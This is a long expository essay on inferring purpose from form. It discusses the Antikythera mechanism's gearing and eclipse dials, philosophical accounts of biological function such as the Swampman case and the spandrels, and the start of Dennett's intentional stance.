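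Freeth found the number of teeth by trial. In his calculation, 27 teeth made the large wheel slightly too fast and 26 made it slightly too slow, so he tried 26½ and got the right rate to nine decimal places. Twice 26½ is 53, the number of teeth Wright had already estimated from the remains of one wheel.

### What the writing adds

All this supports the conclusion that the device tracked the Moon and the Saros cycle, but only for someone who already knows enough astronomy to recognise the significance of 223. The researchers also had help from the inscriptions. According to Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets*, the philologist Albert Rehm had read the numbers 19, 76 and 223 on a fragment as early as 1905–06. So Freeth had reason to hope for 223 before he started counting.

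Small groups of symbols appear between some divisions of the lower dial. Nearly all contain Σ for *Selene* (the Moon), Η for *Helios* (the Sun), or both. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues knew of 16 such groups, one, five or six months apart. They compared the sequence with modern calculations of the eclipses between 400 and 1 BC and found 121 starting dates from which it would match exactly. This is strong evidence that the symbols mark eclipses, since an unrelated pattern would be unlikely to fit at all, but it doesn't show which starting date the maker had in mind.

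The symbols also give the hour, and letters beneath them refer the user to longer inscriptions. Freeth (2014), in *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine*, shows that these inscriptions described the direction from which the shadow would cross, and the eclipse's size and colour. Some symbols mark a lunar eclipse as falling in the daytime, when it would be invisible. Nobody could work out any of this from the gears. Some of the predictions were also inaccurate.

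A user would set the current month on the upper back dial and turn the crank until the lower pointer reached an eclipse symbol, which gave the month of the eclipse but not the day. To find the day, the user then adjusted the crank until the Sun and Moon pointers on the front coincided for a solar eclipse, or stood opposite each other for a lunar one. The front calendar showed the date.

One small dial on the back shows how form can mislead. Its pointer went round once every four years, which became clear when Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism*, read the names of athletic games around the dial, including the Olympics. Researchers had previously taken its four equal sectors to count 76 years, or four Metonic cycles, partly because a fragment mentions "76 years".

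The gears provided a check on the new reading. The main pointer of the upper dial makes five turns in 19 years, and a wheel with 60 teeth survives under the small dial. If a lost wheel with 57 teeth connected them, the small pointer would make 5/19 × 57/60 = 1/4 of a turn a year. The estimated radii of the two wheels, 11.9 and 12.5 millimetres, add up to 24.4 millimetres, the distance between the axles.

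| Part | What the form supports | What the writing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Upper back spiral | A cycle with 235 divisions | The divisions are months, with the names used in a local calendar |
| Lower back spiral | A cycle with 223 divisions, some of them marked | Which marks mean a solar eclipse and which a lunar one, and the hour |
| Small dial with four sectors | A cycle in four equal parts | Each part is a year, with its athletic games |
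| Planets on the front | Bearings for some lost gearing | References to the points where planets appear to change direction |

The mechanism's form gives the least support for inferences about its planetary display. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* reconstructs the front with a separate ring for each of the five planets then known, and takes details such as a "little golden sphere" for the Sun from an inscription. The gearing that would have moved the planets is conjectural.

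### The holes under the calendar ring

The front calendar's form and writing seem to conflict. The calendar is a movable ring inscribed with the months of the Egyptian year, which always had 365 days. A circle of holes for a pin lies beneath it. The usual explanation is that the user moved the ring by one hole every four years to allow for leap years. This would require 365 holes, but only about 80 survive. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues estimated that there were originally 363 to 365, close to what they expected.

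Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, used newer measurements and got a different answer. They assumed the maker had spaced *N* holes evenly round a circle. Because the ring is broken, they let each piece have its own shift and rotation. They also allowed for two kinds of error, one towards or away from the centre and one along the circle. They had to estimate 22 unknown quantities together from 79 holes on six pieces.

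Their best estimate for *N* was 355.2, with a 68 per cent probability that the true value is within about 1.4 of that. When they left out the holes next to cracks, the estimate fell to 354.1. On the full data, 354 holes are about 229 times more probable than 360, and 365 is about seven standard deviations from the best estimate. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so the holes suit a lunar calendar better than the Egyptian one written above them.

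The estimate depends on the assumption that the holes were evenly spaced. More than three quarters of the circle is missing, and if the maker spaced the holes differently there, the surviving ones wouldn't show it. Not everyone has accepted the new count, and *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front Dial Parts* (2025) still gives the ring 365 holes.

Even a ring with 354 holes wouldn't rule out the leap-year explanation. Moving the ring by one hole would shift a 365-day calendar by 365/354, or about 1.03 days. The error would reach a full day only after about 32 leap-year adjustments, or nearly 130 years. A craftsman might have accepted that error, especially if he already had a tool for dividing circles into 354. The hole count is therefore good evidence of what the maker did, but much weaker evidence of the maker's purpose.

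### If the gears jammed

It is harder to tell whether the mechanism ever worked. Its teeth are triangular, so a wheel driven at a steady speed makes the next one speed up and slow down slightly as each tooth engages. The teeth are also unevenly spaced, and some wheels may have turned off-centre. Edmunds measured these irregularities in the scans. *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism* (Szigety and Arenas, 2025) simulates both kinds of error on a computer.

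The shape of the teeth made little difference, but the irregularities caused jamming. In 30 simulations with Edmunds's measurements, the mechanism jammed 90 per cent of the time. The eclipse train ran for 121 days on average, although it was supposed to track an 18-year cycle. Large wheels did worst, because the same angular error moves the centre of a large wheel further while its teeth stay the same height. In one fairly mild scenario, the wheel with 223 teeth and its partner jammed in 168 of 200 trials.

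Szigety and Arenas conclude that either the mechanism never worked or its original errors were smaller than those Edmunds measured. They favour the second possibility because two thousand years of corrosion may have deformed the wheels, many of which are incomplete, and the scans may not show the tips of the teeth precisely. They also doubt that anyone would build something so complex that didn't work. This last reason is weaker than the others because it assumes something about what the maker wanted, which is part of what the evidence is supposed to establish.

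If the maker's intention determines what an artefact is for, the mechanism was for predicting eclipses even if it jammed from the day it was finished, just as early flying machines that never left the ground were for flying. The wheels with 53 teeth are equally good evidence of that intention whether or not they turned.

The causal-role account, which the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, implies the opposite. It defines a part's function as its present contribution to something the whole system can do. Cummins accepts that this leaves no room for malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood. On Cummins's account, the heart no longer has that function, so it isn't failing at it. By the same reasoning, a mechanism that always jammed was never for prediction, and the fragments in Athens aren't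 for prediction now. That is hard to accept for artefacts, since people return faulty goods to shops because they don't do what they are for.

A third answer depends on whether earlier instruments of the same kind worked, much as selected-effect accounts explain a biological trait's function by what earlier instances of the trait did. Cicero describes a bronze globe made by Archimedes. When someone turned it, the Moon followed the Sun at the proper distance and eclipses occurred at the right times. If the Antikythera mechanism was a bad copy of such an instrument, it could have inherited its purpose from earlier ones that worked.

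Edmunds concluded instead that the device was mainly an educational display, because errors in the Moon pointer would have hidden the changes in speed that the pin and slot were there to produce. The simulation supports this reasoning. Even with gears just accurate enough to avoid jamming, the Moon pointer's typical error was 9.5 degrees, more than the 6.5 degrees of variation. The dial for the games also fits a display, since nobody needs gears to keep track of a four-year cycle. Freeth and colleagues suggested in 2008 that the dial was meant to show human festivals alongside the cycles of the heavens. But a model for teaching people that eclipses are predictable needs the same gears as one for predicting them, so it is hard to tell the two purposes apart from form alone.

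### Design without a designer

Whatever the mechanism was for, somebody designed it. Animals have no designer, but biologists still describe some of their traits as designed for a task. Thompson was content to identify such natural design by its fit, but Allen and Bekoff, a philosopher and an ethologist, ask for more. On their account, a trait is naturally designed for a task if it meets two conditions:

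1. The task is one of its biological functions, which for them usually means an effect that helped ancestors with the trait to survive and reproduce.
2. Natural selection has progressively modified the trait's structure so that it performs that function better.

Allen and Bekoff count scratching fleas as a function of a dog's paws, but they wouldn't say that the paws are designed for scratching unless the paws have some special adaptation for it. Their example of design is the play bow, in which a dog lowers its chest and leaves its hindquarters in the air to tell other dogs that what follows is play.

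The second condition means that nobody can establish natural design from a single animal. Most lemurs have flat nails on nearly all their toes but a claw on the second toe of each foot, which they use for grooming. The claw looks designed for grooming, but if lemurs' distant ancestors had claws on every toe, it may just be the one that never changed. To find out, a biologist has to compare lemurs with their living relatives and with fossils.

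### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known warning against reading purposes into form is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Four tapering triangular surfaces sit under the main dome of St Mark's in Venice, each with a mosaic of an evangelist in the wide upper part and a man below him pouring water into the narrow corner. Gould and Lewontin argued that putting a dome on four round arches always produces these triangles, and that the artists made use of them afterwards. The pictures fit so well, though, that a visitor might think the surfaces were put there to hold them.

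They thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake. Biologists who divide an animal into traits and look for the purpose of each will always find one, because if one story fails they can try another. But a trait may be a by-product of something else, or may have acquired its present use long after it appeared, so a plausible story is weak evidence of its purpose.

One reply is that engineering can show whether a form was unavoidable. Daniel Dennett objected that builders knew other ways to fill the corners under a dome, and the engineer Robert Mark argued that the triangular surfaces help to hold the dome up. If they are right, Gould and Lewontin chose a poor example of a by-product, but their main point holds because the surfaces still aren't there for the sake of the mosaics.

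Engineering is most useful for inferring purpose when a function requires a precise feature that a by-product would be unlikely to have, as modelling the Moon's motion required a factor of 53. The lens of a fish's eye is a ball, and a uniform ball would blur the image. For a sharp image, the material must bend light more strongly at the centre than at the edge, by a particular gradient. Fish lenses have roughly that gradient, and so do squid lenses, which evolved separately.

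Comparison and experiment can also test an explanation that form only suggests. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. The shells are white inside, so the birds may be removing something that attracts predators, but they may also be protecting the chicks from sharp edges. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues placed broken shells at different distances from eggs, and predators took more of the eggs that lay close to a shell. Kittiwakes, which are also gulls, nest on narrow cliff ledges that few predators can reach, and they leave the shells where they are. Sharp edges would be just as dangerous to their chicks, so the comparison favours the predator explanation.

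Gould and Lewontin objected to tests that left out the obvious alternative, not to tests like these. In one study, male bluebirds attacked a stuffed male near the nest, and their own mates, much more before the eggs were laid than afterwards. The researcher interpreted the attacks as a defence against raising another male's young. But he had shown the same dummy to the same males each time, so they might have learned that it was harmless. He could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

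### When one specimen is enough

The Antikythera mechanism is the only one of its kind, yet the case that it tracked eclipses is very strong. The number of divisions on the dial, the 223 teeth on the large wheel, the factor of 53 and the pattern of the symbols all fit the same cycle. They wouldn't agree like this if the fit were a by-product, and the maker must have chosen 223 teeth deliberately. Researchers could also compare the mechanism with Babylonian astronomy, from which they knew what numbers an ancient astronomer would care about.

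One specimen isn't enough to answer other questions about the mechanism. A second copy would help to show whether the uneven teeth were cut that way or damaged in the sea, and whether makers usually put 354 holes under a calendar of 365 days. One gear has a regular pentagon at its centre that nobody has explained. It may have had a use, or it may be left over from marking out the wheel, as Gould and Lewontin would suspect. The second explanation would be more likely if the same pentagon appeared on wheels with different functions in other instruments.

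Biologists need a comparison set more often, because a trait can persist long after its use has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes palaeontologists who could not yet say whether early dinosaur feathers were for display or for warmth. A single feathered fossil is consistent with both uses. We would expect feathers for warmth mainly on small species and on the young, which lose heat fastest, and feathers for display to differ between adults and young or between males and females.

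## The heart and its instant duplicate: whether purpose depends on history

A healthy adult heart pumps about five litres of blood a minute, and its closing valves make two thuds with each beat. Philosophers agree that pumping is the heart's function and thudding isn't, but they disagree about what makes this so. Some think it depends on what earlier hearts did for the animals that had them, and others think it depends on what hearts do now. The disagreement makes no difference for an ordinary heart, but it matters for a heart that has never worked and for one that works perfectly but has no ancestors.

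### Five accounts of the pumping and the thudding

In Larry Wright's 1973 analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and if Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, since animals with good hearts lived to have offspring with hearts. Thudding also results from having a heart, but nobody has a heart because hearts thud. Wright meant his analysis to cover artefacts too, such as chairs, which are there because people can sit on them.

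The selected-effect account replaces Wright's general "because" with natural selection. In Karen Neander's version, a trait's function is what earlier traits of the same type did that helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes behind it. Earlier hearts thudded as well as pumped, but thudding isn't the heart's function because it didn't help ancestors to survive or reproduce. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a broader version in which, roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because they performed that function. Something new can also derive a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before, but the shade is still for concealment, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for.

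Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), rejected the assumption that a function has to explain why a thing is there. His causal-role account explains how a system's parts make possible something the whole system can do. A part functions as a pump, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity, if it can pump and the analysis explains the capacity partly by citing this. The heart's pumping helps explain how the circulatory system can carry food and oxygen round the body, but its thudding doesn't. However, the thudding would count if somebody analysed the chest's capacity to make noises. Cummins replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. A good one explains a sophisticated capacity by simpler and different ones, and explaining a noisy chest by a noisy heart doesn't do that.

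For Christopher Boorse, X performs the function Z when X is doing Z and this contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system. He distinguishes performing a function from having one. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting a soldier, but it doesn't have that function because pocketbooks don't regularly do this. Boorse takes an organism's goals to be survival and perhaps reproduction, and hearts regularly contribute to them by pumping. Tugby describes an awkward consequence that Neander pointed out. If nearly everyone wears glasses, noses regularly contribute to people's well-being by holding them up, so this would be a function of noses. Heart sounds would likewise have a function if doctors regularly use them for diagnosis. Boorse accepts that these would be new functions.

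According to the organizational account, which Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out in 2009, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organization of a system that produces and maintains the part. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it sends oxygen to the lungs and liver, which keep the body going, and to the heart's own muscle. Making thuds is not a function because the thuds don't help to maintain the body. The system must also have different parts that contribute in different ways. This requirement excludes a candle flame, even though the flame keeps itself alight by melting and vaporizing its wax.

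So the five accounts mostly agree about an ordinary heart. They give different answers in four other cases.

| Account | Heart that can't pump | Break in a gas hose | Heart formed by chance | Straws now used as wind chimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | For pumping, if "it" means hearts in general | For releasing gas | No function at first | Depends on what explains why they are there |
| Selected-effect | For pumping, and failing at it | No function | No function | For drinking, until people copy or keep them as chimes |
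| Causal-role | Not for pumping | For releasing gas, relative to one analysis | For pumping | For making music |
| Boorse | For pumping, because hearts typically pump | No function | Performs the function of pumping | For making music |
| Organizational | Disputed | No function | For pumping, almost at once | Outside the account |

### A heart that can't pump

Some babies are born with a heart whose left side is too small to pump enough blood to the body. The selected-effect account handles this case well because it bases the heart's function on what ancestral hearts did, so the baby's heart is still for pumping and is malfunctioning. Millikan makes a related point about derived functions. When a device that produces other things has to work in abnormal conditions, its products may be unable to do their jobs.

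The philosopher Paul Davies thinks the account can't have this advantage. If an organ is a heart because its function is to pump, an organ that can't pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that structure should also help determine an organ's type. The baby's organ has chambers and valves, so it counts as a heart, and hearts are for pumping.

Cummins's account doesn't allow for malfunction, as the example of the Antikythera mechanism showed. Davies and Arno Wouters argue that this matters little for biology, because biologists can study functions without a concept of malfunction. Wouters suspects that the demand for one comes from the philosophy of mind, where some people hope to explain mistaken beliefs as malfunctions. A defender of Cummins can still say that the baby's heart can't do what other hearts do and that the baby will die without surgery,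 just not that the heart is supposed to pump.

Boorse explains that claim by statistics. Neither a stopped heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective, because hearts typically pump. Critics objected that if a pandemic stopped most hearts, pumping would no longer be typical, so the stopped hearts would no longer be defective. Boorse answers that we should count hearts over a longer period. If the whole earth went dark for two days, he says, seeing would still be a normal function of the eye. Tugby reports one estimate that Boorse's period runs from two lifetimes to a thousand years. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes malfunction depend on the past, which many people hoped to avoid by rejecting the selected-effect account. What matters for Boorse is that hearts regularly pumped in the past, whether or not selection favoured them for it.

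Defenders of the organizational account derive the norm from the other organs. The liver and lungs can keep working only if something pumps blood to them at a suitable rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly is failing the rest of the body. But when a machine takes over the pumping, the baby's body maintains itself without the heart, and it isn't obvious why the heart should be pumping rather than the machine.

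### A break in the hose

Boorse's best-known objection to Wright comes from *Wright on functions* (1976). In its example, a scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He switches it on and notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The gas escapes because of the break, and the break is still there because gas is escaping. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so his analysis implies that the break is for releasing chlorine.

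Wright's account would exclude too much if "there because" referred only to how something came to be there and not to why it remains. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm or attracted mates, and remained in many birds because they were useful for flying. Biologists want to count flying as a function of feathers whichever use came first.

Supporters of the selected-effect account have a better reply, because the break isn't a copy of earlier breaks that released gas. But some of them have loosened the requirement of copying, because brains form new concepts and immune systems make new antibodies within one lifetime, and it would be odd if none of these had functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals by Frédéric Bouchard and Justin Garson in which things can acquire functions by outlasting others or by being retained when others are not.

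If persisting is enough to give something a purpose, the broken hose is a counterexample again. Suppose a building has a hundred laboratories where hoses often break. Staff mend the harmless breaks within a day, but breaks that release chlorine last a week because whoever finds them faints. Before long, most of the breaks in the building are dangerous ones, and they are there because they release gas. Anyone who thinks persistence can substitute for reproduction needs a further condition to exclude these breaks.

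Boorse's own account correctly implies that the break has no function, since the leak doesn't serve any goal of the scientist's. (If a rival had cut the hose on purpose, it would serve the rival's.) The break also has no function on the organizational account, because it isn't part of a system whose parts maintain one another. On Cummins's account it does have a function, relative to an analysis of how the laboratory makes people faint. The account can also assign functions to the parts of a process that ends in disease or death. Some commentators think this is an advantage, and others think it shows that the account no longer captures what biologists mean by "function".

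### A duplicate with no ancestors

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing his articles. Davidson thought its words would mean nothing. Philosophers of biology have since used the case to test theories of function, because Swampman has a heart that pumps but no ancestors.

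On the selected-effect account, Swampman's heart has no function, so it can't malfunction. Suppose one of its valves fails a week after he appears. A surgeon who knew nothing about the swamp would say the valve had stopped doing its job, and would replace it. The account implies that she was wrong to think the valve had a job, even though the operation succeeded. This is probably the strongest objection to the account, because all her medical knowledge applies to Swampman.

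Millikan accepts the result. She is defining a theoretical term for use in biology, so people's intuitions about an imaginary case don't count for much. She can also explain why the surgeon succeeds. The surgeon relies on how hearts are built, and Swampman's is built the same way. But she can't explain why Swampman has a heart by saying that hearts pump. That explanation is true of everyone else, and the selected-effect account is meant to capture it.

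Another objection is that the physician William Harvey knew in the seventeenth century that the heart was for pumping blood, though he knew nothing of natural selection. But he could recognize a function without knowing what made it one, just as doctors could recognize measles by the rash before anyone knew about the virus. Neander's own answer is that she is analysing the concept biologists use today.

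Some familiar properties depend on an object's past, so two identical objects can differ in them. A forged banknote may match a real one down to the last fibre and still be a forgery because of who printed it. The selected-effect account can therefore coherently hold that two identical hearts differ in function, strange as that may seem. But the comparison doesn't show that having a function is more like being a genuine banknote than like being able to carry a load, which depends only on what the object is like now.

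González de Prado Salas argues in *Whose purposes?* that the purposes evolution introduces belong to lineages, not to individual organisms or their traits. If so, even an ordinary person's heart has a purpose only as a member of a lineage of hearts. That would weaken any attempt to explain an individual's own aims by natural selection.

Accounts based on the present more readily allow that Swampman's heart has a function. On Cummins's account, it is for pumping from the first beat. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions* (1987), would agree, since for them a trait's function is an effect that tends to help its bearer survive. They describe their theory as related to Boorse's. Boorse can say that the heart performs the function of pumping, but whether this is normal for Swampman's kind depends on what his kind is, and he isn't human if a species is a line of descent.

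The organizational account gives Swampman's heart a function only after a few beats. His body didn't produce the heart, but by then it is supplying the heart with oxygen, and the two maintain each other. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the account still depends on history in other cases. A mother's milk, for example, maintains her baby but does nothing for the glands that produce it. To count feeding the baby as their function, we have to follow the cycle into the next generation, where the baby grows up with milk glands of her own. Her glands are then there because earlier glands produced milk, as Wright's analysis requires. Moreno's group can reply that parents and offspring together form one organization that maintains itself across generations. That saves the definition but gives up much of the independence from history that made the account attractive. The heart's case is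 unaffected, because the heart benefits from its own pumping.

### Why the past isn't more behaviour

In the selected-effect account, "history" means how a thing or its predecessors came to exist, not how the thing has behaved while someone watched it.

If two systems are in exactly the same physical state now and the same things happen to them from now on, they will behave in the same way or, if chance plays a part, have the same probability of doing any given thing. Their different pasts can affect what they do only by leaving traces in their present states. Swampman has the same traces as Davidson, so he seems to remember Davidson's childhood.

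Watching Swampman for a year would give the same diachronic evidence of purpose as watching Davidson for a year. Swampman would go to the kitchen when he was thirsty and try the back door if the front one was locked. A scan of his body would give the same synchronic evidence too. Someone would need other evidence, such as a witness's account of the lightning strike, to tell that his heart lacked a history of selection.

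In practice, form and behaviour are good evidence of history. A working heart is so unlikely to arise by chance that anyone who finds one can safely infer that it had ancestors. The selected-effect account is therefore easier to apply than the Swampman case suggests. But we can't learn from real hearts whether their ancestry or their present work gives them the purpose of pumping, because nearly all of them have both.

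### Straws that became wind chimes

The two are easier to separate in tools, because people can quickly give a tool a new use. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe tested how people judge such cases in four preregistered online experiments, each with 768 to 800 adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

In the first, participants read about an object that somebody had designed for one purpose and a whole town had then agreed to use for another. In one story, metal tubes were made as drinking straws, and the town decided to use them only as wind chimes. Other participants read the story with the two purposes swapped. Similar stories paired blankets with towels, ice cube trays with organizers, and washboards with percussion instruments. Each person rated their agreement with one statement from 0 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The statement was either that the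 tubes were the way they were *so that* they could serve a purpose, or that the tubes were *for* that purpose.

People thought the original purpose explained the object's features much better than the new one did, but when asked what the object was for, they slightly preferred the new purpose.

The other three experiments asked only whether the object was for its new purpose. One varied whether everybody or nobody in the town used the object in the new way, and separately whether everybody or nobody agreed that it should be used that way. Another combined use and agreement, and varied whether the object was good at its new job. The last tested whether success mattered in itself or only as a sign that the object's structure suited the job. Its stories involved accidents, such as five chemicals getting into some artists' crayons during manufacture. People setting off fireworks later tried the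 crayons for "pyrronifying", an invented process that required something to burn bright yellow. Versions of this story differed in whether the crayons worked and whether those five chemicals were the ones usually involved.

| Experiment | Statement | Mean rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purpose explains the features | Original purpose: 4.92 | New purpose: 3.09 |
| 1 | The object is for the purpose | Original purpose: 3.88 | New purpose: 4.36 |
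| 2 | The object is for the new purpose | Everybody uses it so: 4.18 | Nobody does: 2.96 |
| 2 | The object is for the new purpose | Everybody agrees to: 3.91 | Nobody does: 3.22 |
| 3 | The object is for the new purpose | Town has adopted it: 3.45 | Town hasn't: 2.95 |
| 3 | The object is for the new purpose | Good at it: 3.91 | Bad at it: 2.49 |
| 4 | The object is for the new purpose | Good at it: 3.19 | Bad at it: 1.46 |

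In the last experiment, a suitable structure made no significant difference. Joo and colleagues conclude that people can think an object has a purpose without thinking that the purpose explains anything about it.

The evidence for this distinction is good, but the evidence that participants preferred the new purpose is weaker. That preference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas the preference for the original purpose as an explanation is about nine-tenths. Both figures come from a follow-up analysis that wasn't preregistered. Each participant also rated only one purpose, so the experiment can't show whether the same person would accept both.

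Some of the results don't fit any of the five accounts very well. Agreement in the town raised the ratings about as much when nobody acted on it as when everybody did, although an agreement that nobody acts on contributes nothing to anyone's goals. In the third experiment, objects that were good at a job averaged 3.83, above the midpoint of 3.5, even when nobody used them for it or thought anyone should. Some participants may have taken "for making music" to mean "suitable for making music". By contrast, the objects that worked in the accident stories averaged only 3.19, below the midpoint, so success alone wasn't always enough.

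In *From artifacts to human lives*, Prinzing and Knobe later collected 13,720 observations to test whether people judge the purpose of a knife and of a life in the same way, and found striking similarities. Such studies are good evidence about what people mean by "purpose", but weaker evidence about hearts, since most people could be wrong about what makes pumping a heart's purpose.

### Whether functions depend on goals

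Tugby argues that a general theory of function needs goals, because the selected-effect account covers too little and Cummins's covers too much. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging now seems to be a function of the flippers even if selection originally favoured them for something else. Cummins's account would give functions to mist that produces rainbows and to rocks that widen a river's delta, but nobody thinks that the mist is for rainbows or that the rocks are for widening deltas.

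Cummins lets the observer's interests decide which capacity of a system to analyse. This avoids a regress. If a part's effect counted as a function only when it contributed to a function of the larger system, we would need to know what gives the larger system its function, and so on without end. Tugby objects that hearts would have been for pumping even if nobody had taken an interest in them.

Goals would stop the regress without an observer. Digging counts because it contributes to the turtle's reproduction, while a delta has no goal for the rocks to serve. Tugby adds that this account can keep what is right about the selected-effect account without making history part of the definition of function. Hearts that contributed to survival in the past are why there are more hearts now, so what hearts do still helps explain why people have them.

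One difficulty is that a part may contribute to the goals of several systems. A bird that eats insects helps to keep itself alive and the insect population steady. Tugby denies that oncogenes, which promote cancer, have a function, because they damage the organism. But a tumour grows and resists treatment, and if it counts as a system with goals, the oncogenes contribute to them. Tugby can say that they have a function for the tumour and none for the patient. A complete function claim would then have to name the system, but its truth would still not depend on anyone's interests.

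The deeper objection is that "goal" needs explaining as much as "function" does. Ernest Nagel tried to explain goals by patterns of behaviour and the mechanisms behind them, but Tugby thinks this fails. He appeals instead to powers, which are real present properties directed at outcomes that may never happen. A glass, for example, has the power to break even if it never does. But if every power is directed at an end, so is the mist's power to produce rainbows, and Cummins's problem seems to return. Tugby answers that only certain powers of complex, suitably organized systems are goals. This is plausible for a turtle. For simpler cases we have to decide how much organization is enough, and people who disagree about whether a marble in a bowl has a goal will probably disagree about that too.

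### Norms from a web of habits

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), take the organizational account from organs to behaviour. They want to explain how an action can go wrong without referring to evolution. (Another recent version, which Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, presents, bases biological purposiveness on regulatory control.)

Barandiaran and Rama start from habits, which maintain themselves. Walking home by one route makes it easier to take that route tomorrow, much as a river deepens the bed that guides it. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But an animal has a whole web of habits that support or interfere with one another, and they think that keeping this web going is the animal's most general goal. More specific goals form a hierarchy beneath it. A party guest who wants a glass of ginger ale needs both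 a glass and ginger ale. If there is none in the fridge, he can try the pantry or go to a shop.

They describe goals as attractors, the states towards which a system tends to move, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. But they point out that if a goal were just whatever state a system ends up in, no system could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore count behaviour as goal-directed only if it has the right structure from start to finish. The goal has to shape how the action begins, and the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. After success, the agent moves on to something else. After failure, it adjusts its method, tries another or gives up in favour of a related goal. Someone who repeats the same movement regardless of its results isn't pursuing a goal by repeating it.

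Barandiaran and Rama's main example is the A-not-B error, which Jean Piaget described. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A while a baby of 8 to 12 months watches, and the baby finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it at place B in full view. After a few seconds' delay, the baby often reaches for A again. Babies do better if they stand instead of sit on the B trials, and they make the mistake less reliably when they only have to look. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the error is a failure of coordination, in which the habit of reaching towards A conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. Babies also look at the adults more after reaching for the wrong place, which suggests the babies expected to find the toy there.

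This reply solves the problem of the ball in the valley, because the baby has failed even though its arm ends up at A. It works less well when a whole web of habits has adapted to something harmful. Suppose a man's friendships, work and evenings all revolve around drinking. His habits support one another, so it is hard to find a failure of coordination, though he may be making a terrible mistake. Barandiaran and Rama could point to his body, since he needs a working liver to keep up any of his habits. They acknowledge that habits depend on the body, but leave aside how the body's norms carry over to behaviour.

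They also deny that artefacts have genuine purposes. A torpedo that misses a ship, circles and tries again does much of what they require of a system after a failure. They would say that it only follows a goal someone else gave it, because its continued existence doesn't depend on its success. This distinction is principled, but it depends on self-maintenance rather than the structure of the behaviour. Someone who doubts that goals require self-maintenance will treat the torpedo and the baby alike.

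Swampman has all of Davidson's habits as soon as he forms, since they depend on the present state of his nerves and muscles. Each habit would soon be maintaining itself, even though he had never practised it.

### More than one kind of function

Perhaps "function" has more than one meaning, so no single account is right. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, described the state of the debate as consensus without unity. Garson distinguishes two questions biologists ask about a trait. A selected-effect function answers why the trait is there, and a causal-role function answers what it does. Palaeontologists often can't find out what selection favoured in an extinct animal, but they can work out from a fossil how its jaw moved.

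Pluralism deals easily with the hard cases. Swampman's heart has the causal-role function of pumping but no selected-effect function. Drinking explains why the straws have their shape, but they now make music. Pluralism also fits the difference Joo and colleagues found between explaining an object and saying what it is for.

The drawback is that "What is the heart for?" has no single answer until the speaker specifies which kind of function they mean. Someone who confuses the two can easily draw a bad conclusion about malfunction, because only the selected-effect kind implies that a part is supposed to do something. For example, showing that an oncogene contributes to a tumour's growth establishes what the oncogene does, but not that it is malfunctioning when the tumour shrinks.

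Geneticists ran into this problem in 2012, when the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, assigned biochemical functions to 80 per cent of the genome. Many people took this to mean that very little of our DNA is junk. Critics replied that the project had counted DNA that merely takes part in biochemical activity, and that natural selection seemed to be preserving a far smaller share. A pluralist can say that both sides were using "function" in a legitimate sense. But the question of how much of the genome is junk was about the kind of function that would explain why the DNA is there, which the 80 per cent figure didn't measure.

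## The drinks machine and the chess program: the intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer wants to know what it will do next. Its history doesn't help her much, and a list of what each circuit is for would take longer to read than the game takes to play. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, begins with her problem. He describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. If it pays to treat something as having beliefs and desires, he calls it an intentional system. ("Intentional" is a technical term here for states that are about something, as a belief about the weather is. It doesn't mean "deliberate".)

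### One chess program, predicted in three ways

A weak chess program might count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. It considers each move it could make and each possible reply, then chooses the move that leaves it with the best score after the opponent's best reply. A player could leave a pawn as bait where the program's queen can take it. If the queen takes the pawn, the player can cut off her retreat and capture the queen on the following move.

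From the physical stance, she would predict the program's move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but that nobody could finish the calculation. The physical stance is mainly useful when something has broken. A computer that is unplugged or full of flood water won't make a move, and she can predict that only from the physical stance.

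From the design stance, she assumes that every part will work as designed and works out what the program's rules imply. Taking the pawn gains a point, and no immediate reply wins it back, so she predicts that the queen will take the pawn.

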